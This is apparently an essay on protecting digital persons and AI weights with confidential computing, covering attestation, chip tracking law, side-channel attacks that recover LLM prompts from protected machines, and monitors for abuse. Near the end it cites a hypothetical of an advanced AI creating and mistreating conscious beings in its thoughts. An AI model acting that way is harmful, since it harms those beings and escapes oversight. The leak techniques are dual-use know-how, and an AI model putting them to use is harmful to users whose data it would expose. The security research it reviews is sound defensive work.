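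Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They suggest monitoring every copy of an AI model by using strong security to keep its weights inside a data centre and watching that data centre closely. This is probably the easiest of these ideas to adapt to a cap on minds, since inspectors would watch a few buildings instead of every computer. It would also concentrate the minds in places where one operator or government had power over all of them.

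Ansari considers attestation with today's commercial hardware a near-term prospect, but thinks that a version able to resist states with physical access still needs research. He argues that the work is urgent because rules on chips are easiest to impose while a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. He estimates that this period could end between 2032 and 2036, around the time the hardware might be ready. For treaties, he recommends hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. That may be enough to catch a state running a large training project over several months, but it helps less with a mind file that someone can copy once and keep.

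### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal mandate is the US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop companies smuggling advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections.

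Chips could also report their location. In a method that Ansari describes, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four milliseconds must come from less than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could sign replies from another place.

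In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He acknowledged they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

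By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances were good. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had not endorsed it in November. Two related bills in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

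In the same week, while Congress was still debating a tracking requirement, NVIDIA announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install a program called Fleet Intelligence. The program can report where each processor is if the US government wants to check.

The act would not limit how many copies of anything run. It covers only exported chips, and the mechanism it requires concerns a chip's location, not the software loaded on it. Its most useful result for a cap on copies of F would be a list of where advanced chips are, which could help inspectors look for machines outside the scheme. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. A host with an unlicensed copy of F could evade inspection even more easily by switching the copy off for the day.

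## Protecting digital persons from their hosts

An instance cap limits how many copies a host can start, but the copies already running also have reason to fear the host, because whoever operates an ordinary computer can do almost anything to the software on it. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that someone who controlled a digital person's virtual environment "could have almost unlimited control over them". If server owners could run whatever they liked, people might experiment on digital copies, force them to work, or publish them so that anyone with a server could abuse them.

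Karnofsky also describes the opposite case, in which a digital person who controlled their own environment, or whose controller looked out for them, could live without hunger, disease or severe pain. Nobody could hit them if the software did not transmit the signals of a punch. He concludes that a world of digital people would need effective enforcement of basic human rights. Attested hardware could enforce some, but not all, of these rights against a host.

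### A host's powers, one at a time

Suppose Mira is a digital person running on the Oslo server, and F is her mind file. On an unprotected machine, the host has every power in the table. The middle column shows how memory encryption and attestation affect each power if nobody has broken the chip's security.

| What the host could do to Mira | Effect of memory encryption and attestation | What else would help |
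|---|---|---|
| Read her thoughts | Removed, apart from indirect traces | Software whose memory use does not depend on what she thinks |
| Alter her memories or character | Detectable | Backups, to repair damage |
| Copy her | The host gets only an encrypted file | A registry that controls the key |
| Reset her to an older state | None | A record of her latest state that the host can't change |
| Pause her | None | A trusted clock, which reveals the pause afterwards |
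| Slow her down | None | A trusted clock |
| Delete her | None | Backups on other people's machines |
| Feed her false input | None | Signed messages from people she knows |

This hardware restricts the host's power to read more than any of its other powers. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Intel TDX, a host that tries to read protected memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the data. The host can still write to that memory, but an integrity check fails when the protected software next uses the damaged part. The host could therefore ruin some of Mira's memories but could not secretly make her more obedient. Changing her software before launch would change the measurement.

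Attestation alone doesn't prevent cloning or rollback, so Mira would also need the registry and a counter kept outside the host's reach.

The host can still pause or slow a protected machine because it decides when the machine gets processor time. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so a year at a hundredth of her normal speed would give Mira less than four days of life. From the inside, she would notice only that the world seemed to be moving very fast. Her software could detect the slowdown by counting its own steps against a clock that the host can't slow, such as the one AMD's Secure TSC feature provides. If it normally takes 1,000 steps a second but takes only ten, someone is withholding processor time. She could learn of a pause only after it ended.

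A host could also hurt Mira by leaving her running without a network connection. If she ran at a hundred times human speed and the host cut her connection on Friday evening, she would have spent 200 days alone by Sunday evening. Her software could limit her isolation by putting her to sleep after an hour without messages. A host could then pause her by blocking the network, but it can pause her anyway.

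Nothing in the processor stops the host from switching off the power and wiping the disk, so Mira would also need encrypted backups elsewhere.

Everything Mira learns about the world also passes through the host. If she has her sister's public key, the host cannot forge her sister's letters, but it can delay or discard them. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu et al., 2025) assumes that the operator of a protected data service can drop honest users' inputs and add inputs from invented users (Sybils). Mira's host could likewise block her sister and introduce her to twenty invented friends. She could refuse strangers unless someone she already knew had vouched for them with a signature. Signed camera footage would help less, because the host could place a screen in front of the lens.

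All these protections restrain whoever runs the machine. The company that wrote Mira's software could still build in a command to edit her memories, and the hardware would attest to that software as accurately as to any other, so someone she trusts has to read the code.

### Whether a mind can check its own hosting

Suppose Mira asks for an attestation report, and her software shows her a valid one containing a random number she has just chosen. She still doesn't know whether she is running on a protected machine. Like the protected program in the forking attacks, she moves from one state to the next by a rule, f(S, I), where S is her current state and I is her sensory input. On an ordinary computer, the host controls both. It can relay her number to a genuine protected machine and show her the answer, show her a false result, or write into S a memory of having checked everything yesterday.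 It could therefore give her any experience she might have on a protected machine.

Her check is therefore weak evidence. If she believes that 90% of hosts are honest and that every dishonest host fakes a successful check, then after a successful check she should still be 90% confident that her host is honest. If only half the dishonest hosts fake one, her confidence should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

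Her sister can run a more reliable check from outside, because the host cannot edit her memory or choose what she sees on her screen. She sends her own random number from her own computer and checks the signature, the measurement and the chip's identifier. The result may never reach Mira, since the host controls the connection, but her sister can use it to complain to the licensing authority or go to court. However, no attestation report would reveal a second Mira running elsewhere from a readable copy of F.

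Restricting the key addresses this problem. If F exists only in encrypted form, and the trust company releases its key only to attested machines, nobody can wake Mira on an ordinary computer. She no longer has to check anything, because being awake is evidence that she is on a protected machine. But if the clinic that scanned her kept an unencrypted copy of F, or the host forged a report with a stolen signing key, she could wake up unprotected and notice nothing unusual. The best time for her to examine these safeguards is before the scan, when the host does not yet control her senses.

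Companies have begun to standardise this kind of key release for AI models. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, published by the security company OPAQUE. A model's builder signs a list of conditions, and a key broker unlocks the weights only for a machine whose attestation evidence meets them. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, although the public test suite uses artificial certificates and does not verify GPU evidence cryptographically.

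One of the company's executives said the standard "protects the model from the customer", but it protects the builder's interests. Mira could use the same format to set her own conditions, such as ruling out hosts in certain countries and processors with known flaws. She would have to sign them on a machine she already had reason to trust. Withdrawing access would also affect her differently, because it would both protect her from the host and stop her from running.

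A mind on genuine hardware could detect when its host was tracing its activity, which is one kind of abuse. A project page by Hornetz and colleagues (2026) proposes a monitor inside the protected machine that could detect signs of tracing, such as an unusual number of page faults. These are interruptions that occur when a program tries to use memory the host has blocked. On an ordinary computer, the host could falsify the monitor's readings.

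### What a host can still observe

The protected machine shares caches and other parts of the processor with the host's software, so the host can learn something about the machine's activity without reading its memory, through leaks called side channels. Hornetz and colleagues ran language models inside TDX virtual machines and, from the host, reconstructed what users had typed. The reconstructions were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers needed to observe each prompt only once, and all three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable.

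The leak occurred while the main processor was converting the text into tokens, so protecting the GPU would not have helped. It exposed text on its way into the model, but not the model's internal activity. If a digital mind were built on a language model, a similar leak would let the host read the text sent to that mind.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues built SNPeek to measure such leaks on AMD's SEV-SNP, and used it to find previously unnoticed ones in three privacy applications. In one, a malicious query running inside the protected machine passed data to the host at 497 kilobits a second or more. At that rate, a host could obtain a 32-byte key in about half a millisecond and the 40-kilobyte transcript of a long conversation in under a second, but a one-terabyte mind file would take about six months. This leak required a program inside the machine to cooperate with the host, so Mira should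 be wary of any tool her host supplies, even a calculator, if it runs beside her in protected memory.

An emulated brain might leak more information than a language model. If the software saved time by skipping neurons that were not firing, its pattern of memory access would depend on what the emulated person was thinking. Nobody appears to have tested this. Hornetz and colleagues fixed a leak in language model tokenization by making the program's memory accesses look the same whatever the text was, with an acceptable loss of speed. Doing the same for a whole brain would mean giving up the time saved by skipping inactive neurons.

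Chip makers leave most of the work of preventing these leaks to software developers. Intel's notice *TDXRay* (2026), named after the research, describes the leak as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and says that software inside the protected machine can prevent it. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) puts all the techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model but says that two features of AMD's Zen 5 processors address some of the leaks. Zhang and colleagues report that page-level and cache leaks remain unmitigated on AMD, Intel and Arm designs.

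Outsiders can sometimes discover a leak by planting false secrets. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts to AI companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. Three providers are a small sample, and the disconnection doesn't show how any secret leaked. Mira's sister could plant a false secret too, for example by mentioning a nonexistent bank account in a letter and seeing who tried to use it.

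### What existing services protect

AI companies already sell or test protected services, mostly to assure customers that nobody will read their prompts. Apple has run Private Cloud Compute on its own chips since 2024. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Google supplies the machines, but Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved. This is fairly close to what Mira needs. A trust acting for her could take Apple's place and decide which software her host may run.

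Apple combines confidential computing with other measures to stop side channels. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software too, and promises to publish all the binaries. It also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware in use. For components that could expose user data, it requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker could not defeat the check on its own.

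One of Apple's five requirements, "stateless computation", would be dangerous for a digital person. It means that the server keeps nothing after processing a request. This is meant to protect users' privacy, but a mind whose memories were in that data would lose them after every conversation.

Google's *Private AI Compute* uses attestation and encryption to connect a user's device to a sealed part of Google's cloud, which runs on the company's own AI chips. According to Google's technical brief, administrators cannot get into the protected programs. The security firm NCC Group (2025) audited the design and said Google had robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise (quoted in The Hacker News, *Google Launches Private AI Compute*, 2025). The design protects mainly against outsiders and rogue employees, but a digital person's main worry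 may be the organisation hosting it.

Of the three designs, only Anthropic's has protecting the model among its stated aims. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) lists its goals as securing the model's weights and keeping users' data private. The design uses a small loader and a key server, much like the arrangement for F. Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by other organisations, and described all of this work as early research.

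The design protects the weights as a valuable asset of their owner. Anthropic's full report with Pattern Labs lists the model owner, the data owner and the company that provides the computers as the three parties to AI inference. The model is not one of them, so the design does nothing to stop the model's owner from altering, resetting or deleting it. OpenAI's similar service, Private Inference, was in a closed test with a small group of companies in November 2026, according to the Russian technology site ixbt in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

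### When the seal keeps inspectors out

Hardware that prevents a host from accessing a digital mind also shuts out anyone trying to help that mind. Bostrom and Shulman argue that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse, and that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. The online post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents it as an advantage that neither the provider nor anyone with a subpoena can obtain users' queries. If a customer mistreats a mind on a rented protected machine, the cloud company can't see the abuse and can give the police only encrypted data. A census of digital minds would also have difficulty detecting an unlicensed copy on such a machine.

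The hardware could attest to facts about a mind without revealing its thoughts. Approved software could sign reports of how many instances it runs and whether it has followed certain rules, and sign nothing else. Some existing work takes a similar approach. According to ixbt, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing checks customers' requests for signs of misuse without OpenAI keeping the data. Anthropic has considered requiring a safety classifier's signature before its loader will run a model. Miller explains how an auditor can compare published code with public logs of what ran, without access to anyone's prompts.

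Remote attestation can reliably count the copies of a digital mind that run on approved software. A host with an unlicensed mind would use other software, and its report would contain a measurement that the inspector did not recognise. A hospital or bank that had written its own program would also produce an unrecognised measurement. To rule out unlicensed minds, inspectors would have to examine everyone's private code, or every protected machine would need a published base layer able to recognise a mind in whatever it loaded. No such layer exists, and an operator can disguise a neural network without changing what it does.

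Some rules of treatment are easier to attest to because software can measure whether a host has followed them. Mira's software could record every pause, change of speed and restart from an older file, each timed by a trusted clock. It could also confirm that she was able to write to an advocate of her choice each week. Each report would be a short list of numbers that reveals nothing about her thoughts. But a cruel host could obey all these rules and still fill her life with threats, lies and invented friends who turn against her.

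Detecting that kind of abuse means looking at how she feels. A monitor inside the protected machine could examine her mind and report "distress" or "no distress" once an hour, which would reveal at most 24 bits a day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing a digital inspector's code so that everyone could verify how it works. The monitor's code would also have to be public, since hidden code could leak information through a covert channel.

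Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if mistreatment were rare. Suppose it watches a million minds, 100 of whom are being mistreated. If it catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other minds, it would flag 99 mistreated minds and 9,999 who were not, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If inspectors opened a mind after every alarm, they would invade the privacy of almost ten thousand other people to find 99 victims. They could ask the person first, but someone might have designed that person not to complain. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect a mind when others have engineered the consent, and they say people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its creation.

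The host could also discard the monitor's messages, so inspectors would have to treat a missing report as an alarm, although an ordinary network fault looks the same. Tying the reports to Mira's lease would be a mistake, because a host could then get her switched off by blocking them. A better response to a missing report would be to move her to a neutral host and ask her what had happened. If the Oslo host refused to cooperate, the registry could restore her from a backup once her lease there had expired, but she would lose her most recent memories, which might include the abuse.

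Privacy could also protect an abuser who is a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an advanced AI could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and mistreat them, which they call "mind crime", and think that regulations may have to extend to private thought to prevent it. A record of pauses and restarts would not show this mistreatment. To detect it, a monitor would have to examine the AI's thoughts and recognise a mind within them.

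Protected hardware could strengthen an oppressive government of digital people. Karnofsky imagines rulers who rebuild the virtual environment so that it returns to an earlier state whenever someone is about to replace them. He notes that outsiders could still hack, alter or destroy the server. If the rulers controlled the approved software and ran it in protected memory, the first two would be much harder, and outsiders might be able to stop the regime only by destroying the machine along with everyone on it. Splitting an emergency key among independent holders would let outsiders intervene, but enough of those holders acting together could read and copy everyone inside.
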